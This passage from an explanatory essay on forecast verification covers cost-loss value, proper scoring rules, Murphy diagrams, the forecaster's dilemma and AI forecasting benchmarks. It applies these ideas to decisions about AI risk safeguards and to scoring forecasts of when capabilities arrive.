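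Users with low cost-loss ratios act on small risks, so they need forecasts that distinguish between low probabilities. An ensemble of 10 runs cannot distinguish a 1% chance from a 4% one, since a single run counts for 10%. Richardson (2000), in *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF ensemble prediction system*, found that standard scores made ensembles of 10 and 50 look similar, though the larger one brought substantial benefits to a range of users. He also estimated that the extra information in the European ensemble was worth as much to users as many years of improvements to the model. He later calculated that, for an event that happens once in a hundred cases, users with low ratios could benefit from several hundred runs. Human forecasters who round to the nearest 5% also lose detail at low probabilities.

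The advantage persists in AI weather models. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compared an AI ensemble with Aardvark, an AI model that gives a single yes/no answer. One day ahead, the yes/no forecast had value for ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, and the ensemble for ratios between 0.01 and 0.89. For unusually strong winds, the ensemble had the higher peak value, 34% against 23%, but it had value only up to a ratio of 0.25, compared with 0.28 for Aardvark. Neither had any value a week ahead.

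### When the more accurate forecast is worth less

In 1987, Murphy and Martin Ehrendorfer showed that a more accurate forecast can be worth less to some users, because no single measure captures every aspect of accuracy. Doswell and Brooks explain this result as showing that accuracy determines value only under several simplifying assumptions.

This can happen even when both forecasters are perfectly calibrated. In another invented example, an event happens in 100 of 1,000 cases:

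| | Forecasts | Brier score | Value at α = 3% | Value at α = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 86% in 50 cases, 6% in 950 | 0.060 | 0% | 36% |
| Forecaster B | 19% in 500 cases, 1% in 500 | 0.082 | 37% | 0% |

Forecaster A has the better Brier score because A identifies a small group of cases where the event is very likely. But a user with a threshold of 3% would take protection in every case, even those with A's lowest forecast, so A's forecasts don't help them decide. With B's forecasts, the same user can safely skip protection in half of the cases. If this user replaced B with A because of the Brier score, they would lose all the benefit of having forecasts. A Murphy diagram shows such reversals by plotting average losses at every threshold.

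Richardson's results show why the Brier score can mislead here. Evaluators often convert it to a skill score, on which 0 means no better than always forecasting the base rate and 1 means perfect. That skill score equals the combined value of the forecasts to users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Most of those imaginary users have ratios far above those Richardson found in real studies. For heavy rain, which occurred in 2% of cases, the European ensemble had a Brier skill score of only 0.06, but the users it suited best got about 60% of the value of perfect forecasts.

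With more than two possible outcomes, the link between accuracy and value is weaker still. *On the Nature of the Nonexistence of Ordinal Relationships* illustrates this with an orchard owner who has three ways to respond to three kinds of weather. A more accurate forecast is not necessarily more valuable. A company choosing between safeguards, restricted access and delay is in a similar position if attacks can be small, large or catastrophic.

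*Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) tests whether forecasts with good scores lead to good decisions. It compares the European Centre's physics-based ensemble with ArchesWeatherGen, a machine-learning model, using forecasts for 2021. The two had similar accuracy and calibration for temperatures 15 days ahead. The paper then simulates farmers who use the forecasts to decide whether to protect crops from frost. Farmers whose crops die only in severe cold paid up to 15% less with the machine-learning model, while those with more sensitive crops paid up to 11% more. For heat warnings 10 days ahead, the machine-learning model cut costs by up to 9% at high temperatures. The models differed little for wind farms promising power to the grid.

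Better calibration across all forecasts therefore did not guarantee better decisions. Raeth and Ludwig also measured a narrower kind of calibration: how closely the costs a user would expect from a forecast matched the costs that followed. Models that did better on this measure generally led to decisions with lower costs. The farmers in the study were hypothetical and always chose the action with the lowest expected cost. The researchers invented the costs because they could not find any published weather decision with its costs written out as a function. People applying the method to AI would face the same lack of published cost functions.

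*Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecasts under Compounding Extremes* (Olivetti, Messori and colleagues, 2026) also found that the better model depends on the user. In some southern European cities, the European Centre's physics-based model caught more events and was better when protection was cheap, while its AI model raised fewer false alarms and was better when protection cost more.

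### When the loss is extremely large

Any set of yes/no forecasts that misses some events loses its value if the possible loss is large enough. At a cost-loss ratio of 0.1%, following Finley's forecasts would cost about eight times as much as always protecting, because of the 23 missed tornadoes. As L grows while C stays fixed, α approaches zero and eventually falls below the lowest probability the forecaster ever gives, so the user should protect regardless of the forecast.

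For example, a $100 million safeguard that fully prevents a $10 billion loss has a threshold of 1%, so the company should add it if the forecast is 3% but not if it is 0.5%. If the loss is $1 trillion, the threshold is 0.01%, and the company should add the safeguard with either forecast.

Some people argue that because human extinction would be a practically infinite loss, any protection with a finite cost is worth buying, even when the danger is very unlikely. In the simple model, they are right. It would also follow that the decision is the same whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 20%, so money spent on settling forecasters' disagreement between those figures is wasted.

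The one exception within the model is a forecaster who never misses an event. Their forecasts keep a value of 1 − F however large the loss, because users can safely stop protecting when there is no warning. For extinction, though, nobody could build up the record needed to show that a forecaster never misses.

The argument depends on what protection costs. Pausing AI development for decades might mean giving up trillions of dollars' worth of new medicines and other benefits. If a pause costs $5 trillion and would prevent a $100 trillion loss, it is worthwhile only if the probability of that loss is above 5%, a threshold well within the range where forecasters disagree.

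Protection can also create a risk of the same catastrophe, for instance if a pause hands the lead to a careless developer. Suppose that acting prevents a fraction r of the original risk p but adds a new risk q of the same loss. It prevents an expected loss of rpL, and its expected cost is C + qL, so acting is worthwhile when:

p > C/(rL) + q/r

As L grows, the first term shrinks toward zero but the second stays the same. If the pause halves the original risk and adds a 0.5% risk of its own, the threshold stays above 1% however large the loss is. A forecast that moves from 0.5% to 3% would then change the decision.

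Partial protection alone doesn't restore the forecast's value. If a safeguard always prevents 60% of the loss, the threshold C/(rL) still approaches zero as L grows. But a filter that stops most ordinary criminals might do almost nothing against the kind of attack that could kill billions. If the loss is a thousand times larger and the share prevented is a thousand times smaller, the threshold stays the same.

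Forecasts also matter when a government cannot afford every protection. Suppose it can fund only one of two programmes. The first would halve the risk of extinction from an engineered virus, and the second would cut the risk of extinction from an uncontrolled AI system by a fifth. The loss is the same in both cases, so its size doesn't affect the choice. The government should choose the first programme if the risk from the virus is more than 40% of the risk from the AI system, which means it needs forecasts of both.

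A huge potential loss does not justify an expensive safeguard if the event is rare enough. A 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $1 trillion is an expected loss of $10 million, which does not justify a $100 million safeguard. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, assumes that the loss has an upper limit, so the cost-loss ratio cannot shrink to zero. As the event becomes rarer, its base rate eventually falls below that ratio, and the cheapest default is never to act. Forecasts then reduce the expected loss only if warnings are much rarer than the events. The extinction argument makes always acting the default because it lets the loss grow without limit while the probability stays fixed.

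### Avoiding the worst totals

The cost-loss rule minimises average expense over many decisions, but some users care more about avoiding a ruinous total. For them, Richardson replaces money with utility, a measure of how good or bad each outcome is for the user. Someone who would be ruined by a loss should act at a lower probability than C/L.

Stephenson studied the total loss over a series of forecasts. His example has 30 daily forecasts of a hazard, such as a freeze, that occurs on average once in 30 days. Protection costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent. The forecaster can catch more events only by accepting more false alarms. A false alarm rate of 8% gives the lowest average total, but a user who wants to minimise the total exceeded in only one such month in 100 would do best with a rate of 23%.

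On Stephenson's figures, the average total is 0.81 of a single loss at the lower false alarm rate and 0.99 at the higher one, compared with 1.00 for never acting. A cautious user who accepts the higher rate gives up nearly all of the average savings, but reduces the chance of two or more unprotected events in a month from roughly one in ten to one in forty.

A regulator might reasonably make this trade if society could recover from one major AI-enabled attack but not from several in quick succession. Stephenson's calculation assumes that events are independent, and he notes that clustering would make extreme totals even more important. Misses could well cluster in AI. If several companies use the same test and it fails to detect the same weakness, they may all release dangerous models at about the same time.

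### Trust lost through false alarms

The formula for V also assumes that users follow every warning, but they may stop after enough false alarms. Olivetti and colleagues extended relative economic value to include this loss of trust, along with losses that build up when a forecaster misses several events in a row. These additions often substantially changed their conclusions about which forecasts were worth more.

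In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith model the share of people who obey warnings as depending on the threshold for issuing them. In their simplest case, every forecast probability from 0 to 1 is equally common and the share who obey equals the threshold, so half obey if the forecaster warns at 50%. For users with a cost-loss ratio of 10%, solving their equation gives a best warning threshold of about 59%, compared with 10% if everyone obeyed. The assumption about obedience is extreme, and studies of real hurricane and tornado warnings disagree about whether false alarms make people less responsive.

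AI companies could run into this problem if their tests flagged nearly every new model and executives got used to overruling them. Raising the alarm threshold may then be sensible, but the forecasters should still publish their true probabilities. Otherwise a regulator who would act on a 1.5% risk would hear nothing about a 40% risk.

Users may also misjudge how good the forecasts are. *What is the true value of forecasts?* models people who learn from experience whether to rely on a forecast, instead of knowing its statistics from the start. They get less than the theoretical value, and the shortfall is greatest for users with intermediate cost-loss ratios and forecasts of intermediate skill.

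### Value curves for AI risk forecasts

It is unclear whether anyone has published a value curve for forecasts of AI risk. The published curves described above are all for weather forecasts. The formula could also be used for AI, but H, F and s have to come from a record of forecasts and outcomes, and that record hardly exists for serious harms.

Finley's record had 2,803 forecasts and 51 tornadoes. Even so, if the tornadoes were independent, the hit rate would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. A set of 40 AI forecasts with two harmful events could only produce a hit rate of 0%, 50% or 100%, and one more hit or miss would change the whole curve.

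Evaluators can still use the formula to work out how good forecasts would have to be. A regulator with a threshold of 1% can safely skip protection only if the event follows fewer than 1% of the forecasts that give no warning. To be 95% confident of that from the record alone, it would need about 300 such forecasts in a row with no event.

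## Choosing a scoring rule that fits the decisions

Forecasting tournaments usually rank people by a single score, and the choice of score favours some users over others. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 planned model releases are dangerous, and that two forecasters assess them all:

| | Forecasts | Dangerous releases in each group | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster X | 5% for 200 releases, 0% for 800 | 10 and 0 | 0.0095 |
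| Forecaster Y | 50% for 8 releases, 0.6% for 992 | 4 and 6 | 0.0080 |

Y has the better Brier score. For X, each of the 10 dangerous releases adds 0.95², or 0.9025, and each of the 190 safe releases rated at 5% adds 0.0025. The total is 9.5, or 0.0095 per release. The same sum for Y is 8.0.

A company with a cost-loss ratio of 2% should still prefer X. With X's forecasts, it protects 200 releases at 0.02 of a loss each and misses nothing, for a total expense of 4 losses. With Y's forecasts, it protects 8 releases, for 0.16 of a loss, and suffers 6 losses, for a total expense of 6.16 losses.

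At a ratio of 20%, the order reverses. X never gives a probability that high, so the company protects nothing and suffers all 10 losses. With Y, it spends 1.6 to protect 8 releases and suffers 6 losses, for a total of 7.6.

For ratios between 0.6% and 5%, the total is 200α with X and 8α + 6 with Y. The two are equal when α is 6/192, or about 3.1%. Users with ratios below that do better with X, and users with ratios between 3.1% and 50% do better with Y. Above 50%, neither forecaster prompts anyone to act.

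### Every proper score is an average over users

The Brier score prefers Y because of how it weights these users. Consider a user who acts whenever the forecast exceeds a threshold θ, which equals α in the simple model. Measured in units of the loss, a false alarm costs this user θ and a miss costs 1 − θ. Every proper scoring rule adds up these error costs over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with some set of weights w(θ) that are never negative:

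score = ∫ w(θ) × (error cost at θ) dθ

Proper scoring rules differ only in their weights. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) credits this result to Schervish (1989) and notes that its technical conditions don't matter in practice.

Any such sum is proper. A forecaster who believes the chance is 5% and reports 5% leads every user to the choice with the lowest expected loss under that belief. No other report can do better at any threshold, so none can do better on the sum. The other half of the theorem, that every proper rule is such a sum, is harder to prove.

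The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. If the forecast is 30% and the event doesn't happen, every user with a threshold θ below 30% acted needlessly and loses θ. Adding up these losses from 0 to 0.3 gives the area of a triangle, 0.3 × 0.3 / 2 = 0.045, and doubling it gives the Brier score, 0.3² = 0.09. If the event does happen, every user with a threshold above 30% failed to act and loses 1 − θ. These losses add up to 0.7 × 0.7 / 2 = 0.245, and doubling that gives 0.7² = 0.49.

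The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, uses the weights 1/(θ(1 − θ)). When the event happens, the 1 − θ cancels, and integrating 1/θ from the forecast x to 1 gives −log x. When it doesn't, the same steps give −log(1 − x). The weight is about 101 at a threshold of 1% and 4 at 50%. The range from 0.1% to 10% gets slightly more total weight than the range from 10% to 90%. Under the Brier score, it gets only about an eighth as much weight as that wider range.

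The logarithmic score therefore ranks X first, with 0.0397 against 0.0422 for Y. The Brier score gives only 3.1% of its weight to users with decision thresholds below 3.1%, so X's large advantage for them has little effect on that score.

The drawback of the logarithmic score is that a single wrong forecast of exactly 0% makes it infinite. If one of the 800 releases that X put at 0% had turned out dangerous, X's logarithmic score would have been infinite, while its Brier score would have risen by only 0.001. Dimitriadis and colleagues report that in a real contest to predict solar flares, the Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin's, 0.184 against 0.193, but an infinite logarithmic score.

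The economist Reinhard Selten rejected the logarithmic score because it implies that "small differences between small probabilities should be taken very seriously", but users with low cost-loss ratios often should take them seriously. A tournament can avoid the score's infinite penalty for being certain and wrong by refusing forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%.

### Building a score from the decisions

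An evaluator who knows the decisions can choose the weights first and work out the score from them. In the earlier example of a safeguard that prevents 60% of the loss, the regulator's threshold was 1.5% and the developer's was 6.7%. If these are the only two decisions, every other threshold gets a weight of zero. The regulator's loss was ten times the developer's, so suppose the weights are 10 and 1. The score is then a short table of penalties:

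| Forecast | Release is safe | Release is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5% | 0 | 10.78 |
| 1.5% to 6.7% | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| Above 6.7% | 0.22 | 0 |

A forecast below 1.5% on a dangerous release gets the largest penalty, 10 × 0.985 for the regulator plus 0.933 for the developer, because neither user takes protective action. Over the 1,000 releases, X's penalties total 37.8 and Y's total 65.6. With equal weights, Y would do slightly better, with 11.8 to X's 12.2, so the evaluator has to justify the weights as well as the thresholds.

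This score is proper, but a forecaster who believes the probability is 6% gets the same score by reporting 2%, since both numbers fall in the same row. Spreading the weight over a range of thresholds gives forecasters a reason to be more exact, and it also suits a user who is unsure of the threshold.

If the regulator's threshold is somewhere between 0.5% and 5%, the evaluator can weight all thresholds in that range equally by raising every forecast below 0.5% to 0.5%, lowering every forecast above 5% to 5%, and calculating the Brier score as usual. The result differs from the weighted score only by amounts that don't depend on the forecasts. X now scores 0.00952 and Y 0.00958, so X is ahead. Y's forecasts of 50% score no better than forecasts of 5% would, because this regulator would already have acted at 5%.

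### Drawing and reading a Murphy diagram

When users are too varied for anyone to agree on how to weight the decision thresholds, an evaluator can show the result at every threshold. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) proposed a plot for this in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* and named it after Allan Murphy, who had drawn similar ones in 1977.

To draw a Murphy diagram, choose a threshold θ and treat every forecast above it as a warning. Count the false alarms and misses, multiply the first by θ and the second by 1 − θ, add the two, and divide by the number of forecasts. Repeat for other thresholds, and plot the results with θ along the bottom. Lower is better. The table gives points on the curves for X and Y, along with a user who knows only the 1% base rate. The figures are totals for all 1,000 releases, so the plotted averages would be a thousandth as large:

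| Threshold | X | Y | Base rate only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.95 | 4.95 | 4.95 |
| 2% | 3.8 | 5.96 | 9.8 |
| 3.1% | 5.9 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| 10% | 9.0 | 5.8 | 9.0 |
| 20% | 8.0 | 5.6 | 8.0 |
| 60% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

These figures are lower than the total expenses because they exclude what users of a perfect forecaster would still pay. At 2%, for example, subtracting 10 × 0.02 reduces X's total from 4.0 to 3.8. The relative economic value is therefore one minus the ratio of the forecaster's figure to the base-rate figure. At 2%, it is 61% for X and 39% for Y. At 10%, it is zero for X.

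The area under the curve is half the Brier score. Some authors double the error costs so that the two are equal. A sudden jump at some probability means the forecaster is miscalibrated there. X's curve has no jump at 5%, because exactly 5% of those 200 releases were dangerous. If 20 had been dangerous, the curve would jump upwards.

One forecaster dominates another if the first's curve is never higher than the second's and is lower somewhere. No user in the cost-loss model would then do better with the second forecaster, and no proper scoring rule would rank the second ahead. Dominance is easy to check. The curves are straight lines between the probabilities the forecasters gave, so it is enough to compare the curves just below and just above each of those probabilities.

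Dominance may be rare. Ehm and colleagues tried the method on artificial data, made to resemble a real survey about world events, with ten forecasters and 21 events. One forecaster dominated the other in only three of the 45 pairs. A single forecaster had the lowest curve over a wide range of thresholds, but four others each beat everyone else at other thresholds.

A gap between curves can also be due to luck. Ehm and colleagues compared professional economists' forecasts of US recessions with those of a statistical model over 186 quarters. The economists did better at every threshold, but the 95% confidence band for the difference excluded zero only at low thresholds.

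When two forecasters' curves cross, a user with a known threshold should pick the forecaster whose curve is lower there. A company choosing among the release options in the table has several thresholds, from adding safeguards at a low probability to delaying at a high one, so it could use X to decide on safeguards and Y to decide on delays. If the confidence bands overlap at the user's threshold, the record isn't enough to choose between the forecasters, and the price of their forecasts may be a better reason to prefer one.

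The Australian Bureau of Meteorology has used Murphy diagrams to check its own forecasts. Its meteorologists edit automated thunderstorm probabilities before publishing them. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2024) compared the automated and edited forecasts for the seas north of Australia in the summer of 2022–23. The edited day-ahead forecasts were worse for users with thresholds between 22% and 29%, and as good or better for users with other thresholds.

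This happened because the meteorologists often cut their probabilities to just under 30% to match a separate outlook for emergency services, which uses the category "thunderstorms possible" for chances from 9.5% to 29.5%. These cuts helped users who act at 30% or more and hurt those who act slightly below it. The official forecasts had the better Brier score, but the automated ones were marginally ahead on a score that put equal weight on the outlook's two thresholds, 9.5% and 29.5%. If the second threshold had been 35%, the official forecasts would have scored better however the two thresholds were weighted.

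AI companies could produce the same pattern. If a policy required an outside review for any release with a risk of 5% or more, staff might report 4% for releases they privately put at 8%. The Murphy curve would then jump up at 4%, if there were enough outcomes to draw it.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring only the cases where a disaster happened rewards forecasters for overstating risk, even if disasters are what evaluators care about most. On the 10 dangerous releases alone, Y has an average Brier score of 0.69 and X has 0.90. Someone who gave every release a 100% chance of being dangerous would get a perfect score of 0 on those 10, but 0.99 over all 1,000 releases.

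*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes how often the public judges forecasters this way. After the 2008 financial crisis, the press praised the economists who had predicted it. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. Italy's supreme court acquitted them in 2015.

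Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 10,000 simulated outcomes and three forecasters. The best forecaster knew everything that could be known in advance, the second always predicted the long-run average, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to each of the best forecaster's predictions. Their average errors were 0.64, 0.80 and 2.51. But on the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lowest average error, at 1.16, compared with 1.35 for the best forecaster and 2.04 for the second. When outcomes were easy to predict, the best forecaster also had the lowest error on the extremes, but AI disasters are unlikely to be easy to predict.

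If a tournament scores only the releases that turn out dangerous, forecasters do best by always reporting 100%. Scoring every release but giving the dangerous ones extra weight also rewards overstating the risk, though less severely. For example, if the Brier penalty is multiplied by 10 whenever a release turns out dangerous, a forecaster who believes the chance is 5% does best by reporting 0.5/(0.5 + 0.95), or about 34%.

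Weighting thresholds avoids this problem because the weights are the same whether or not the disaster happens. A score that puts all its weight on thresholds below 5% still penalizes false alarms, and forecasters still do best in expectation at every threshold by reporting the probability they believe.

The same idea works for forecasts of quantities, such as the damage from cyberattacks. An evaluator can ask for the chance that damage will exceed various levels, score each answer, and give weight only to levels above, say, $1 billion. Years without a large attack are still scored, so a forecaster who predicts one every year gets a worse score for the false alarms. When Lerch and colleagues weighted high levels in this way, the best forecaster again came first, scoring 0.018 against the extremist's 0.575.

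Evaluators can also safely select cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, because the forecaster did not know the outcomes when making the forecasts. For example, they can check how many of the releases that a forecaster put above 20% were dangerous.

### General scores and tailored ones

A general score such as the Brier score lets people compare forecasters across tournaments and years. Ideally, Bröcker and Smith want a measure of quality that does not depend on any particular user. A general score is also harder to tailor to a favoured result. Someone who had already seen the results for X and Y could make X win by putting all the weight on the 2% threshold, or make Y win by putting it on the 4% threshold, and both scores would be proper. An AI company grading its own risk forecasts could do the same.

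Tailored scores may also need more data. In another simulation, Lerch and colleagues measured how often a statistical test could tell a correct forecast from a slightly wrong one. When the weight was far out in the tail, the test detected the difference much more often with the ordinary logarithmic score than with the weighted scores, because ordinary cases also contain evidence about which forecast is better. This argument is weaker when the curves cross, since a forecaster's success at high thresholds is then little evidence of how they will do at low ones.

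Even a general score weights decision thresholds, and the Brier score weights them equally, which suits few real users. For AI risk, where many thresholds are low, the logarithmic score is a better general choice than the Brier score. It also underlies measures of how much information a forecast adds.

The best protection against tailoring is to publish the weights before anyone makes a forecast. Ehm and colleagues recommend disclosing the scoring rule whenever forecasters will be paid, and using Murphy diagrams when there are many users or their costs are unknown or confidential. A tournament on AI risk could pay forecasters by a tailored score fixed and disclosed in advance, and also publish a general score and the full Murphy diagram so that others can check whether the result depends on the weights.

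### Tournaments and benchmarks for AI forecasters

AI models now make forecasts themselves, and benchmarks compare them with people. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of 1,000 regularly updated questions about events whose outcomes nobody yet knew. The overall score gives equal weight to "dataset questions", which a program generates from records such as share prices and interest rates, and "market questions", which come from forecasting websites and prediction markets.

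The human standard is set by superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, who answered in 2024. The AI models answer different questions, so the benchmark adjusts for difficulty. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), it subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score and adds back the average difficulty.

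In March 2026 the benchmark changed how it presents results. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) defined a "Brier Index" as 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Without the difficulty adjustment, X would score 90.3 on this index, Y would score 91.1, and someone who gave every release a 1% chance would score 90.1.

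A reader pointed out that for a single question the index depends on the absolute error, which is not a proper scoring rule. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, acknowledged the mistake and published an addendum explaining that the ranking was unaffected. Taking the square root of each forecaster's average doesn't change their order.

The index also keeps the Brier score's equal weights. If the true chance of an event is 1%, a forecaster who says 3% raises their expected Brier score by 0.02², or 0.0004. In spring 2026 the superforecasters' score on market questions was about 0.039, roughly a hundred times that. The error would barely show on the leaderboard, but it would lead a regulator with a threshold of 1.5% to the wrong decision. Metaculus, a forecasting website that also runs contests between people and AI, uses a score that penalizes confident errors more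 heavily.

AI models have caught up with expert human forecasters on ForecastBench and in Metaculus's summer contest. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) reported that several models were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots in the Metaculus contest by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance, compared with about 20 points a year earlier. These are ties in average score, and two forecasters with the same average can have Murphy curves that cross.

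Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the comparison, objected that the benchmark uses the wrong questions. Its *Not So Fast* (2026) gives two of the market questions as examples: whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The company contrasts these with its clients' questions, which cover topics such as new geopolitical situations and emerging risks with little data. It proposes a contest in which public and private decision makers nominate the questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that the benchmark has only yes-or-no questions and doesn't test whether a forecaster can work out what to ask.

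The criticism of the questions is sound, whatever the company's motives. An average over questions gives each one a weight, just as an average over thresholds does, and ForecastBench's weights do not reflect how much depends on each answer. A tournament could weight its questions by the losses at stake, and the score would remain proper as long as the organisers fixed the weights beforehand. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) made a simpler change by adding a test set limited to politics, economics and AI, which leaves out the sports and weather questions common in ForecastBench.

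The easier questions do have the advantage of settling quickly and in large numbers, while decision makers' questions are fewer and may take years to settle. ForecastBench is useful for ranking general forecasting skill if that skill carries over to harder questions, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in the Institute's tests about a year earlier, AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. A company deciding on a safeguard needs a conditional forecast, because it has to compare how likely an attack is with the safeguard and without it. Alexander adds that both people and AI models have kept underestimating AI progress. In summer 2026, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year.

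A forecaster can also score well on market questions by copying the market price. Good Judgment cites the Institute's own finding that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench in August. Among those with enough settled market questions, 442 scored worse than the price they had been given, and none beat it after correcting for the number of tests. A user who can already see the market price should measure a forecast's value against that price instead of the base rate. By that measure, a forecast that copies the price has a value of zero.

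Repeated attempts make the top of a leaderboard harder to interpret. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a survey respondent who noted that with enough entries, one will eventually pass the human mark by chance. This problem would be worse if the best entry were chosen at a single threshold, because fewer forecasts would affect the result.

Tournaments about AI risk have far fewer questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions settled by mid-2025, from a 2022 contest with 169 participants. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. Thirty-eight questions are too few to show which group's forecasts were more useful to someone with a decision threshold of 1%.

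## Scoring forecasts of when a capability will arrive

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 172 questions, and 134 were still open when its organisers scored the first 38. Some of the open questions ask for a date, such as the year when advanced AI first becomes publicly known. Statisticians call such an answer right-censored, because all anyone knows so far is that the date lies in the future, if the event happens at all.

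An evaluator can't wait for every event, because people have to choose between forecasters now. Scoring only the events that have already happened is another case of the forecaster's dilemma, because forecasters who always expect things early do well on whatever came early.

A forecast of when a capability will arrive also has to come early enough for people to prepare. If a company needs a year to build a safeguard, a perfect forecast made a week before the capability arrives is almost useless to it.

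### Adding up the error over every date

Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, explain how to score forecast dates before all the events have occurred. They work at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, where this problem is routine. The Bureau ran week-long flood forecasts for one river system on 665 occasions, and on more than 81% of them the water didn't reach even the minor flood level within the week.

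One of their scores, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), treats a date forecast as a long series of yes-or-no forecasts. For every date s, the forecaster gives a probability F(s) that the capability will have arrived by then. The outcome is 0 on dates before the arrival and 1 from the arrival onwards. The squared difference between the two is the Brier score for that date, and the CRPS adds it up over all dates:

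CRPS = ∫ (outcome at s − F(s))² ds

In this invented example, the capability arrives at the start of year 3, and the probability stays constant within each year to keep the sum simple:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast chance that it has arrived | 10% | 30% | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| Outcome | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared difference | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0 |

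The score is 0.27 years, or a little over three months, and lower is better. If a forecaster names a single date with certainty, the score is the number of years by which they were wrong.

The evaluator can score the same forecast after only two years by stopping the sum at a horizon τ of two years, which gives 0.10. The score is the same whether the capability arrives in year 3 or year 30. Stopping at τ is a form of threshold weighting that puts no weight on later dates, and forecasters still do best by stating their true probabilities for every date before τ. The evaluator must fix τ without looking at the outcomes, because a tournament that closed as soon as the first capability arrived would favour forecasters who expected an early arrival.

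### Why medians allow early scoring and means do not

Many forecasters publish only a summary, such as the median, which is the date by which they see a 50% chance of arrival. The median is the 50% quantile, and other quantiles are defined the same way, so the 10% quantile is the date by which they see a 10% chance. The standard penalty for a forecast of the α-quantile is α for every month the forecast was too early and 1 − α for every month it was too late. For the median, the penalty is 0.5 per month in either direction. For the 90% quantile, it is 0.9 for each month too early and 0.1 for each month too late.

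With a horizon τ, the evaluator counts any later date as τ, in both forecasts and outcomes. This is fair because it doesn't move the point where the probability passes 50%. A forecaster whose median is 2031 can honestly report "after 2028" to an evaluator whose horizon is 2028.

Taggart and colleagues prove that no score limited to a horizon can reliably reward people for reporting their true mean. Suppose two forecasters each give a 90% chance that a capability will arrive in exactly one year. For the remaining 10%, one expects it in 12 years and the other in 60, so their mean waits are 2.1 and 6.9 years. If the evaluator stops at 10 years, both forecasters expect the same results by then. Under any score, the same answer therefore has the best expected result for both, and it can't be the true mean for both.

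### A reversal between six and twelve months

Taggart and colleagues tested these scores on 10,000 simulated products, each of which fails after three random delays in a row. The delays average three months, two months and one month. One forecaster, Hannah, knows the length of the first two delays and the correct odds for the last. Penny and Omar know as much as Hannah about the first two, but Penny thinks the last delay averages half a month and Omar thinks it averages three. Penny's forecasts are therefore too early and Omar's too late. Their average penalties for the 90% quantile were:

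| | Horizon of 6 months | Horizon of 12 months | No horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hannah (correct) | 0.082 | 0.217 | 0.229 |
| Penny (too early) | 0.126 | 0.311 | 0.325 |
| Omar (too late) | 0.096 | 0.509 | 0.593 |

Hannah comes first each time, as she should, but Omar beats Penny at six months and does much worse than her at twelve. Their order changes because Omar's 90% quantile is always at least 6.9 months away, so at the six-month horizon his forecast counts as "after six months" for every product. A fourth forecaster who knew nothing about individual products scored the same 0.096 as Omar at that horizon. The six-month score captures little of Omar's error, most of which lies beyond six months.

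The reversal also depends on which part of the forecast the evaluator scores. Penny beat Omar at both horizons on the CRPS, which uses all of their probabilities. But when the researchers scored only the 21% of products that had failed within four months, Penny beat even Hannah, scoring 0.237 against Hannah's 0.315.

### Comparing an early forecast with a late one

Taggart and colleagues don't model preparation, but the cost-loss rule extends to it. Suppose a company needs 12 months to build a safeguard, which then costs $1 million a month to run. Once a certain capability arrives, each month without the safeguard brings an expected loss of $20 million. It is now January 2027, and the capability will arrive in January 2030. The company plans to have the safeguard ready on the forecast date, and starts building at once if the capability takes it by surprise:

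| | Forecast: January 2028 | Forecast: January 2030 | Forecast: January 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts building | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |
| Safeguard ready | January 2028 | January 2030 | January 2031 |
| Months running too early | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Months unprotected | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Extra expense | $24 million | 0 | $228 million |

The late forecast costs $19 million for each unprotected month, after subtracting the $1 million running cost that the company saves. Both wrong forecasts miss by two years, so they have the same absolute error, squared error and quantile score for the median, even though the late one costs this company more than nine times as much.

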